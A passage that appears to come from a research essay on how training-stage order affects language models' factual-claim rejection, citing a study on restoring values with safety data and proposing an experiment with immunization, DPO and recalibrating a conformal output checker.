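- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on chemistry texts weakened models' values and their resistance to attacks. Mixing in 5% safety data restored both.

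The second result may have a parallel in factual training. Two models could reject equally many false claims after immunization but lose different amounts of that ability during preference training. A developer who tested them only before preference training would miss the difference. The last result suggests that repeating some of the labelled falsehoods during preference training might limit this loss. None of the four studies measured factual accuracy, so both ideas remain untested.

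To test the combination directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with immunization followed by DPO, a second with the stages reversed, and a third with some immunization examples mixed into the DPO stage. They would test each copy after every stage on matched true and false claims.

The developer has to recalibrate the output checker after the last training stage, whatever the order of the stages, because a conformal threshold based on answers from before preference training may no longer meet its target.
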